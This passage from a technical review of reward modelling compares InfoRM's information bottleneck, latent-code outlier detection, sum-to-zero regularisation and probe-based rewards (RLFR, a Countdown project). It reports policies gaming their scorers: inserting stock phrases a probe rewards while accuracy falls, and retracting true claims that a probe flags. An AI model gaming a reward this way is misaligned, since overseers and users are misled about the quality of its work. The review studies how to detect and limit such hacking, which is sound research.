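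The later extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, again found the best results at $\beta = 0.1$, on Anthropic-Helpful. Its indicator of reward hacking (exploiting the reward model's mistakes) rose sharply late in training only when $\beta$ was below 0.1. The paper recommends 0.1 rather than a larger value because heavier compression could discard useful information. Both versions tuned $\beta$ by observing trained policies, which provides information that the labelled set alone does not.

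### Simulated preferences

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation in which a fixed 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters. The instructions for training the proxies and the policy came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels.

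With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and the decline was much worse with the reversed labels. With InfoRM, both rewards rose throughout training in both versions. InfoRM also raised the final gold reward more than enlarging the ordinary proxy did. A KL penalty helped the ordinary proxy up to a coefficient of 0.001, but stronger penalties reduced the final gold reward. None of the tested coefficients matched InfoRM.

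The reversed labels mostly test resistance to noise, because they were not tied to a feature such as length and so created no new spurious correlation. They also change the scores a reward model should learn. If the better response wins only 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and a model that learns much larger differences is fitting the errors. A penalty on information should help prevent this, and so might other ways of restraining the scores.

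A separate run trained the policy on prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks, while the proxies were still trained on AlpacaFarm data with the reversed labels. The policy's final gold reward was much lower than on AlpacaFarm prompts when it was trained with the ordinary proxy, but stayed relatively stable with InfoRM. This is good evidence that InfoRM can remain useful when the task changes and a policy is optimized against it, at least when another reward model defines quality.

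### Accuracy on larger models

The extension used human preferences and four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy of the ordinary reward model, then that of InfoRM. The last two columns show accuracy on held-out data from the training sources.

| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless |
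|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.9, 68.7 | 62.1, 63.3 | 40.6, 46.9 | 57.6, 60.2 | 73.6, 73.7 | 72.3, 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9, 71.2 | 61.1, 61.5 | 44.0, 45.3 | 59.8, 62.7 | 73.4, 73.6 | 70.3, 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0, 72.1 | 61.8, 62.2 | 47.9, 50.4 | 60.3, 61.1 | 73.7, 73.6 | 73.6, 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3, 78.5 | 65.6, 66.2 | 53.9, 54.5 | 59.7, 62.3 | 74.7, 74.4 | 73.6, 73.2 |

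InfoRM was more accurate in all sixteen comparisons on unfamiliar data, while accuracy on familiar data hardly changed in most cases. We would expect this if the bottleneck removed features that worked only on the original source. A developer who checked only held-out labels from that source would usually have seen no reason to add the bottleneck.

The gains are uneven, though. On RewardBench, InfoRM raised accuracy by 3.8 points with Llama 2 but by only 1.2 with Qwen 2.5, whose ordinary reward model was the most accurate. The table also doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

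InfoRM gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which was designed to expose reliance on style. These gains are averages over easy and hard pairs, so they don't show whether InfoRM relies less on style. Losses on easy pairs could have offset a larger gain on hard ones, as happened when researchers suppressed formatting latents.

### Policies trained on human preferences

For each base model, the extension then trained policies on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The strongest competitor to the InfoRM policy was often a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's response, then the percentage in which it preferred the other policy's. The rest were ties.

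| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4, 9.9 | 45.2, 19.9 | 34.9, 28.4 | 39.6, 24.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1, 12.1 | 56.4, 10.6 | 25.1, 27.3 | 24.0, 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5, 9.1 | 61.5, 13.4 | 37.6, 32.9 | 39.6, 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1, 14.7 | 44.8, 19.5 | 29.7, 37.8 | 31.5, 35.5 |

On general requests, InfoRM did far better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. On the two safety datasets, InfoRM was behind for Llama 3 and Qwen and only slightly ahead for Mistral. The bottleneck still helped a great deal on Anthropic-Harmless, where the Qwen policy trained with InfoRM won 69.7% of comparisons and lost 5.9% against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and no KL penalty. Adding the KL penalty to the ordinary reward model helped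 more.

The mix of training prompts seems to matter. One run used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, so the policy trained less on the prompts where hacking was most common. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM beat the ordinary model without a KL penalty by 54.4% to 13.3%. This was a smaller lead than in the balanced runs, presumably because there was less hacking for the bottleneck to prevent. InfoRM beat the ordinary model with a KL penalty by 44.4% to 11.4%.

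The policies trained with InfoRM also wrote substantially shorter answers and refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with ordinary reward models. Miao and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as evidence that the code removed a length bias. Both changes are desirable, but neither is enough to establish the cause, since a policy that exploits its reward less for any reason may write less and refuse less.

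GPT-4 judged all these policy comparisons. Miao and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders to reduce position bias, but they acknowledge that the win rates depend on the wording of the judging prompt. They also used GPT-4's judgments to choose settings for InfoRM. If GPT-4 favours long answers, as automated judges often do, that bias would work against InfoRM's shorter ones. Human comparisons of the trained policies would still be more convincing.

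### Ensembles and weight averaging

Other methods train several reward models, aiming for more reliable scores. An *ensemble* scores each response with all of them, then takes the average or the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Weight averaging combines the models' parameters into a single model, so scoring takes no extra computation.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, InfoRM won more often than it lost against all three ensembles and against weight averaging, on every dataset and base model. On Anthropic-Helpful with Qwen, for example, it had 34.8% wins and 22.0% losses against the averaging ensemble, and 58.2% wins and 15.1% losses against weight averaging. One 2024 result was closer, with 30.3% wins and 29.2% losses against weight averaging on AlpacaFarm.

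An information bottleneck can also be combined with weight averaging. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM alone beat weight averaging on Anthropic-Harmless by 49.3% to 12.2%, while a weight-averaged InfoRM beat weight averaging alone by 67.9% to 7.9%. Averaging presumably reduces errors that differ between training runs. But all the models learn from the same labels, so averaging offers little protection against a spurious correlation that every run picks up, and adding a bottleneck to each run doesn't obviously change that.

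### Detecting outliers in the code

The information penalty keeps codes close to a standard normal distribution only on the labelled set. Their means can be much larger on new text, and the extension uses this to look for reward hacking.

The method first computes codes for responses from the starting policy and records their average $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a new response with code $s$, it then calculates the *Mahalanobis distance*

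$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}.$$

If a code has a single entry, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If it has several, a shift of a given size produces a larger distance in directions where the starting policy's codes vary little. If those codes follow a normal distribution, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The detector flags responses for which this probability is below 1%, and the share of flagged responses is used as a measure of hacking.

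The researchers asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses independently, using three signs: severe repetition, excessive caution, and straying from the request. Across four base models and fifteen datasets, most of the responses it marked were far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's code. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations were not a reliable sign of hacking. Even in InfoRM's code, Euclidean distance didn't separate the hacked responses well. GPT-4's three signs are fairly conspicuous, so these results provide little evidence about subtler failures such as confident factual errors.

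A developer can use the detector even when a different model supplies the reward. In one test, researchers trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and stopped training when InfoRM's latent code showed a rise in outliers. The resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. InfoRM served only as a monitor, so nothing trained the policy to keep its responses from looking like outliers.

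The extension's other use of the distance does train the policy on it. *IBL*, short for information bottleneck latent regularisation, changes the reward to

$$r(x) - \gamma\, D(s).$$

The paper connects this to cautious reinforcement learning. Suppose the score is a linear function of the code. The labels then leave some uncertainty about the right weights, and the lowest score consistent with the data is the estimated score minus a penalty that grows with distance from the labelled examples. This penalty has the same form as IBL under further assumptions, including that the labelled responses come from the same distribution as the starting policy's responses. InfoRM doesn't meet the linearity assumption, because it has a small neural network after the code.

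Adding IBL helped most where the bottleneck alone had struggled. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM with IBL won against plain InfoRM 15 to 26 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with 3 to 12 points on Anthropic-Helpful. It also beat the ordinary model with a KL penalty on both safety datasets for all four base models.

These gains imply that compression alone does not stop a policy from exploiting the score. The paper reports that some hacking remains on harmlessness prompts when InfoRM is used alone, and that these responses deviate in the code. The policy could therefore still push features that passed through the bottleneck outside their usual range, which casts doubt on the premise that raising those features must raise quality. IBL limits how far the policy can move, much as a KL penalty does, but it measures distance in the code instead of in word probabilities.

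The comparisons with IBL also offer some indirect evidence that the bottleneck adds something beyond such a restriction. On Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by 34 to 46 points and the ordinary model with a KL penalty by 54 to 67. On Anthropic-Harmless, for three of the base models, it led InfoRM with a KL penalty by about 6 points and the ordinary model with a KL penalty by 23 to 27. Since the leads over InfoRM were smaller, InfoRM probably does better than an ordinary reward model when both have a KL penalty. Comparing those two directly would be a cleaner test.

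### When compression removes too much

Liu and Shukla, in *Compression at a Cost* (2026), trained reward models with this kind of bottleneck on safety preferences, using several values of $\beta$. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck. Features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. Ordinary reward models had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best bottlenecked one.

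This contrasts with the RewardBench gains in all four of the extension's base models. The training data may explain the difference. Training a code only on safety preferences does little to make it keep information about mathematics or general helpfulness, which RewardBench also tests. InfoRM's data included preferences about helpfulness, so its training would have favoured keeping more. Liu and Shukla describe their bottlenecked models as specialised in auditing safety at the expense of general preference prediction, which fits this explanation.

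Compression may have removed the spurious features as intended and still made the scorer less accurate overall, although proponents of bottlenecks often link removing spurious features with improving accuracy. It is particularly awkward that safety features weakened, since the labels were about safety. A feature that predicts the labels well can still weaken if other features already supply most of the same information, or if it matters for only a few responses.

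The 100% figure, however, concerns recognisable features in sparse autoencoders, and these can miss some of the information that remains after compression. A spurious cue might no longer have its own latent but still affect the score through a combination of others. Changing the cue in otherwise identical responses would show whether it does.

### Noise or an extra network

Compared with an ordinary reward model, InfoRM adds noise, an information penalty, a new encoding layer and a small network that computes the score. Any of these might explain part of its gains.

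Injected noise can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Peng and colleagues provide evidence that noise alone is not enough, since limiting information gave much better results than adding noise to a hidden layer on four of the five movements. But their discriminator learned continuously, and its task was to recognise recorded movement. For InfoRM, the most informative comparison would keep the code and its noise but set $\beta$ to zero. Hacking increased when $\beta$ was below 0.1, which suggests that the penalty matters. However, this evidence comes from one base model and one dataset, and the hacking indicator is computed in the code, which changes with $\beta$.

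The same results suggest that the extra network doesn't explain all of the gains. A model with a weak penalty has the same layers as one with a strong penalty, yet seems to allow more hacking. In the Pythia simulation, the proxy reward models also computed the final score with a small neural network, so InfoRM's advantage there can't come simply from replacing a linear head. The larger ordinary models did use a linear head, which could explain part of their disadvantage on benchmarks. The maze experiment shows that extra layers and noise can account for a large gain.

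### Limiting scores without a bottleneck

The remaining explanation is that InfoRM restrains extreme scores. Its penalty includes $\mu_k^2$, which discourages codes with large means, and the noise makes it harder to produce a large score difference reliably. When training includes a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the strength of the KL penalty, so the policy moves less.

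Simply rescaling scores would not improve benchmark accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Miao and colleagues also tried three learning rates and five KL penalty strengths with the ordinary reward model, and InfoRM outperformed every combination they report. But restraining scores during training can change the ranking the model learns, and results from another method suggest that this can help without a bottleneck.

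Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the length of the last activation vector. A linear reward can be written as

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the activations $h$. They found that $\|w\|$ stayed close to 1 during training, so the model increased the gap between good and bad responses by changing $h$. The lengths of the activation vectors became widely spread and shifted on unfamiliar responses.

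Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization*, adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs. As written, the penalty depends only on the batch average, so scores of 10 and −10 would cancel out and incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues instead describe it as pulling back each extreme score in proportion to its size. With randomly chosen batches, the penalty does discourage a pair's average score from varying between prompts, which the ordinary preference loss does not constrain. In practice, it also made the activation lengths vary much less.

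They tested this on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on both together, using another reward model as the gold standard. An ordinary reward model's rank agreement with the gold model (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best agreement in every setting.

A loss that stops rewarding larger score differences beyond a fixed margin sometimes did better than the ordinary loss on responses from new models. Dividing the score difference by the size of the two scores did worse than the ordinary loss in every case. Moderately limiting the score range may therefore help, but removing all information about magnitude does not.

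The penalty also helped when Hong and colleagues trained policies. The gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the sum-to-zero version. In a larger experiment, the penalty reduced the policy's average response length from 2,180 to 1,337 and raised its length-adjusted win rate from 8.4% to 9.0%. InfoRM's shorter answers therefore don't by themselves show that a bottleneck has removed length, since the penalty had a similar effect without one.

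On RM-Bench, increasing the penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. *SteerRM* had a similar result when it suppressed formatting latents. Apparently, changing the training loss can reduce reliance on style even when no features are selected for removal.

Hong and colleagues also measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that the activations use substantially. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the sum-to-zero model had 33.5 and 33.6. The ordinary model therefore had the more compact representation on the training data, but it did worse on hard pairs and produced the less successful policy. Another group had trained the ordinary model, a public checkpoint, so other differences in training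 may have contributed to these results. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat compactness on the training data as a sign of reliability elsewhere.

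## What happens when a policy is trained on a restricted score

The argument for bottlenecks also assumes that a policy can't raise the remaining features without raising quality. The only direct test is to train a policy on the score. InfoRM did well in such a test when another reward model defined quality, but some exploitation remained in the test with human preferences. In 2026, three groups used probes as rewards and got very different results.

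### Accuracy on a fixed set of responses

The responses in a fixed test set, even one full of unfamiliar text, weren't written to raise the score being tested. Suppose a probe badly overrates a phrasing that appears in one response in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of not including it, so the probe would look very accurate. A policy that writes 12 million responses during training would use the phrasing about 1,200 times even at its original rate, and each high score trains the policy to use it more often.

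An accurate scorer can also provide a poor reward for training. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A linear probe on a frozen Qwen3 model estimated the probability that a response met each criterion, and the weighted estimates made up the reward. GPT-4o labelled 500 responses to train each probe and later graded the trained policies. For comparison, one run used an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts.

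| Scorer | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, so training with every scorer improved it. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the more accurate probes produced worse policies. The probes in the fixed test had the same design as those used as rewards but were trained on more labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored many of the policy's responses close to the maximum, which left little difference between responses to learn from.

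The improvement from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe seems real. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 72 of 100 questions. The trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Using separate criteria for each question may have helped, because a policy can't meet them all by adopting one general style.

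It's harder to attribute the results to the restriction itself. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe was far more accurate than its written verdicts, but training on the probe's scores produced a worse policy. The probe was also the only one of the two trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a linear readout.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, use a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Their policy, Gemma 3 12B, first answers a factual question at length. One probe finds the claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each is false. For every claim the second probe flags, the policy writes a short follow-up that corrects the claim, retracts it or stands by it. Two more probes score the follow-up, one for corrections and one for retractions.

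Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, labelled about 490,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions to train the reward probes. The starting model wrote all of them, so the labelled text was on-policy when training began. It also included many plausible failures, since 73% of the corrections did not fix the error.

With $p$ as the correction probe's estimate that a correction succeeds, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if the text is illegible or badly formatted,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is vague or does not match its stated action,} \\ \min(\max(p,\,0.1),\,0.95) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

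A frozen copy of Gemma judges the first two conditions. Prasad and colleagues describe the combination as the product of the probe's score and the judged qualities. Retractions are easier to write, so their reward is capped lower, at 0.65, and an adjustable penalty keeps retractions near 40% of the total. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves.

The probes are nonlinear. The correction probe uses attention to combine the activations of all the tokens in a follow-up. Each of its 32 attention heads uses one direction to weight each token and five more to score five possible outcomes. Apart from a rescaling of each token's activations, the probe therefore depends on at most 192 directions out of 3,840. This restricts the probe, but all 192 directions were trained to predict the labels, and some of them could still track style.

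### The parts of the 58% reduction

RLFR reduced false claims by 58% on 999 test questions. The table splits this into parts, using the average number of false claims per answer:

| Stage | False claims | Reduction, as a share of the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With follow-ups placed in the answer as it is written | 9.6 | 35% |
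| After counting claims that the follow-ups resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% remains if a developer deploys the policy without the probes. The largest part comes from placing follow-ups in the answer, after which the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of the text. Much of this part needs no training, because the starting model made about a quarter fewer false claims when it wrote its own follow-ups in the same way.

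Training still made a large difference. With one follow-up per flagged claim, the total reduction was about 31% for the starting model and 57% for the trained policy. Fine-tuning on the reward probes' training examples, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

Gemini's grades during training show no collapse. When the policy wrote one follow-up for each claim and left the answer unchanged, the outcomes for correctly flagged false claims were:

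| Training step | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 300 | 13% | 43% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

The policy first learned to retract, which was the easiest way to earn reward. The adjustable penalty then presumably pushed it towards corrections, which were still improving when training stopped.

The trained policy is a small example of how a reward can harm a part of quality that it leaves out. When the detection probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the starting model stood by the claim 37% of the time, but the trained policy never did in this setting. The reward rules give credit for correcting and retracting claims but none for standing by them, so the policy learned to withdraw true statements whenever the probe flagged them. This happened about once per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for these withdrawals.

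Other checks showed little damage. Claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the policy did not simply say less. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while scores on most other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its errors could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

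### How the probes held up

The probe for detecting false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. It caught about 62% of the starting model's false claims and 61% of the trained policy's. On the trained policy's unmodified answers, 88% of its flags were correct. But the reward did not come from this probe, so its stability doesn't show how a probe behaves when a policy is trained to raise its score.

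The reward probes were still useful for selecting among follow-ups written by the policy trained to raise their scores. Choosing among 32 follow-ups raised the correction rate for caught false claims from 17% to 23%, though some of this gain came from the procedure's first step, a majority vote on whether to correct or retract. The rate of successful retractions fell from 36% to 32%.

A more direct test would compare the probes' average score with Gemini's grades at each checkpoint, but the published checkpoint table gives only Gemini's grades. Although those grades show that quality rose, the probes may also have become overconfident, and the gap between their scores and Gemini's grades might have widened with longer training.

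### Which safeguard did the work

RLFR had several protections besides small probes: half a million labels on the kind of text the policy writes, a frozen copy of the model for computing activations, judges that rejected unreadable or vague follow-ups, a KL penalty, and a short training run of 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues did not remove these one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

They also did not train a full reward model on the same labels. Instead, they compared the probes with Gemma itself, prompted to grade follow-ups from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on those grades made more false claims. The prompted judge's low accuracy is enough to explain that failure, so the result is weak evidence for restricting the scorer. The judge had never been trained on Gemini's labels and was poor at recognising good follow-ups. When it chose among 256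 follow-ups from the starting model, 22% of the caught false claims ended up corrected or properly retracted, compared with 34% when the probes chose.

To test whether the restriction matters, a developer would fine-tune an ordinary reward model on the same half million labels and train a second policy with the same judges, penalties and number of steps. If that policy did equally well, the labels and other safeguards would explain the result. RLFR still shows that a policy can improve against a small probe for hundreds of steps. This is useful because computing the probes' rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every follow-up.

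### A correctness probe that collapsed

A much simpler probe failed badly in a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The project used Qwen 2.5 0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver writes an equation that reaches a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. A program can check every answer, so Yeung and Ramaswamy could track both the probe's score and whether the answers were correct throughout training.

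The model was trained for 100 steps on the program's verdicts. A linear probe was then fitted to its activations at the end of its reasoning, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on 406 new problems. Using it to pick one of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Next they made the probe's estimate the entire reward. One run began with the model whose text the probe had learned from, and the other began with the version from before training on the verdicts. The table gives the average score from the probe and from the checking program:

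| Step | First run: probe | First run: program | Second run: probe | Second run: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The program's score fell by 25 points in the first run. Yeung and Ramaswamy also measured accuracy on separate test problems, counting only the first answer in each response. Accuracy fell by 31 points in the first run and 22 in the second.

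The first run is more worrying for a developer because the probe began on familiar text and seemed to work. Both scores had risen by step 20, so a check then would have found nothing wrong, but by step 60 the policy had lost a third of its original score.

The policies learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock expression, such as "step by step" and "this works". The average response contained 2.0 kinds before the probe became the reward and 4.3 at the end of the second run. The correlation between this count and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. One response used all four numbers correctly but produced 84 when the target was 25. The two policies learned different exploits. The first wrote many answers in one response, while the second usually gave only one.

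The probe relied on the style of correct solutions, which made it a good selector but a poor reward. When it chose among 16 answers, the policy had not been trained to raise the probe's score, so style remained a useful clue to correctness. Training the policy on that score made the style common in wrong answers too.

### Combining the probe with a verifier

Multiplying the probe's estimate by the program's verdict prevented the collapse. The verdict clearly provided the protection, because it is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer can't score above 0.1 whatever the probe's estimate. The resulting policy's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a policy trained on the verdict alone. This difference was not statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one response per problem, so the probe may not have improved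 accuracy.

RLFR also multiplies its probe score by judgements of clarity and specificity, which don't measure truth. These can keep a policy from being rewarded for gibberish, but a false correction that is clear and specific can still receive whatever score the probe assigns.

In another Countdown run, the probe picked four of every eight responses for the policy to learn from, while the program's verdict remained the reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly better than with the verdict alone, but the average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91. A probe can therefore change a policy's behavior just by choosing its training examples.

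When a program can check the answers, a probe may add little even as a detector. In a separate arithmetic experiment on another 0.5-billion-parameter model, a planted bug gave full reward for a wrong number that appeared in the prompt. The policy learned to copy the number, and a linear probe detected the copied answers almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt worked just as well. When the reward also required visible working, the policy solved the problems instead of learning to disguise the copying, so there was no disguised copying for a probe to detect.

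Yeung and Ramaswamy's project was small, with one task, one training algorithm and one run from each starting point. They repeated their tests of the probe's accuracy and its use in selection with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where selection gave a gain of 8.6 points, but they did not repeat the test of the probe as a reward. They also did not train on a less restricted scorer, which might have failed earlier or later than the probe. They did show that a linear probe with near-perfect accuracy on the starting policy's text can fail within 60 training steps.

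Several differences could explain why RLFR avoided this. Its probes learned from hundreds of thousands of failed corrections in the same format as the successful ones, which makes format a poor clue to whether a correction succeeded. Its learning rate was also ten times lower, and its KL coefficient was larger. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in a matched neutral style before fitting the probe, but they did not try it.

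The same problem appears with sparse features, though the evidence is very thin. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* uses SAE latents associated with success to choose among a robot's possible movements. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed one of four tasks, the same as with random movements. The unmodified model completed all four. Four attempts are too few to measure a success rate, and the experiment only selected movements, without training the policy on the score.

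### Frozen and live activations

Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model. Prasad and colleagues argue that because gradients can't flow through the frozen copy, the policy has to learn to write better text instead of changing its activations to suit the probe. The equation below shows what freezing changes. If a probe reads the live policy, its score $r_\theta(y)$ depends on the policy's weights $\theta$ as well as on the text $y$. The gradient of the average score then has two terms:

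$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more probable. The second changes the activations so that the same text scores higher. Freezing the copy makes the second term zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning already leaves that term out because it treats each reward as a plain number. Freezing still keeps the probe matched to the activations it reads, but the policy can find text that the probe overrates.

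In the Countdown runs, the probe read activations from a copy of the policy that Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced with the latest version each round. The activations could therefore change between rounds. But the stock expressions were visible in the text and were associated with correct answers from the start, so a probe reading a permanently frozen copy would probably have given them high scores too.

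The activations may have changed as well. Before the probe was used as the reward, adding its direction to the model's activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After the first run, adding the probe's direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding a random direction at one strength, but 5.2 points lower at twice that strength. The test used only about 100 partial solutions, so these differences could well be due to chance.

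A probe that still works on a trained policy's live activations may do so only because reinforcement learning barely changed them. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the activations stayed almost the same, and the old probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos concludes that such checkpoints can't test whether a probe survives change. In RLFR, the reward probes selected equally good follow-ups whether they ran on the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's, but that policy also stayed close to its starting point, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token on the claims in its answers.

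### Closing one route can open another

A developer who finds that a policy exploits length may remove length from the score, but training still pushes the policy to raise whatever else the score favours. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a correction that moves this pressure from one unwanted feature to another.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is $g \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists features such as length and confidence and $g$ gives their weights. If the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's text with covariance $\Sigma$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts their averages by

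$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g.$$

Let each feature have variance 1 and let $\beta$ be 1. The score gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and the correction sets the weight on length to zero. The shift in confidence depends on how the two features go together in the starting policy's text:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in confidence with the original score | Shift after removing length |
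|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, longer answers are less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats. The pressure towards length had been cancelling the pressure towards confidence, so confidence rises when the pressure towards length is removed. In the second row, the same correction halves the rise in confidence. A benchmark with fixed responses can't distinguish these cases, because they depend on the correlation between length and confidence in the policy's own text.

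Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test set the same. After training, one policy has improved with no side effects, one has improved but shifted towards another unwanted feature, one has shifted without improving, and one has become worse because the correction went too far. Any score computed on the test set is therefore identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward of each response. Measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features on the trained policies' text distinguishes the four policies.

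They also produced the effect in practice. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on an ordinary reward model and subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each setting:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for predicting correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
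| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, and sycophancy showed no reliable change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

The experiment doesn't fully show whether the policy dropped caveats because optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence or because the length penalty was too strong. Caveats take up tokens, so a length penalty directly encourages a policy to drop them, whether or not the reward model scores confident text higher. The penalty's size was also fixed in advance instead of being matched to how much the reward model relied on length. Removing exactly that reliance would be closer to what a bottleneck is meant to do.

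A published correction for length bias can leave reward models biased toward shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a 2025 length calibration on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models ended up scoring shorter answers higher. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than their original length bias.

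A bottleneck can change the weights on many features at once, so it can shift optimization pressure onto more features than a correction for length can. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the measurements needed to rule out a substitution. Even a full set of measurements covers only the features the developer thought to include.
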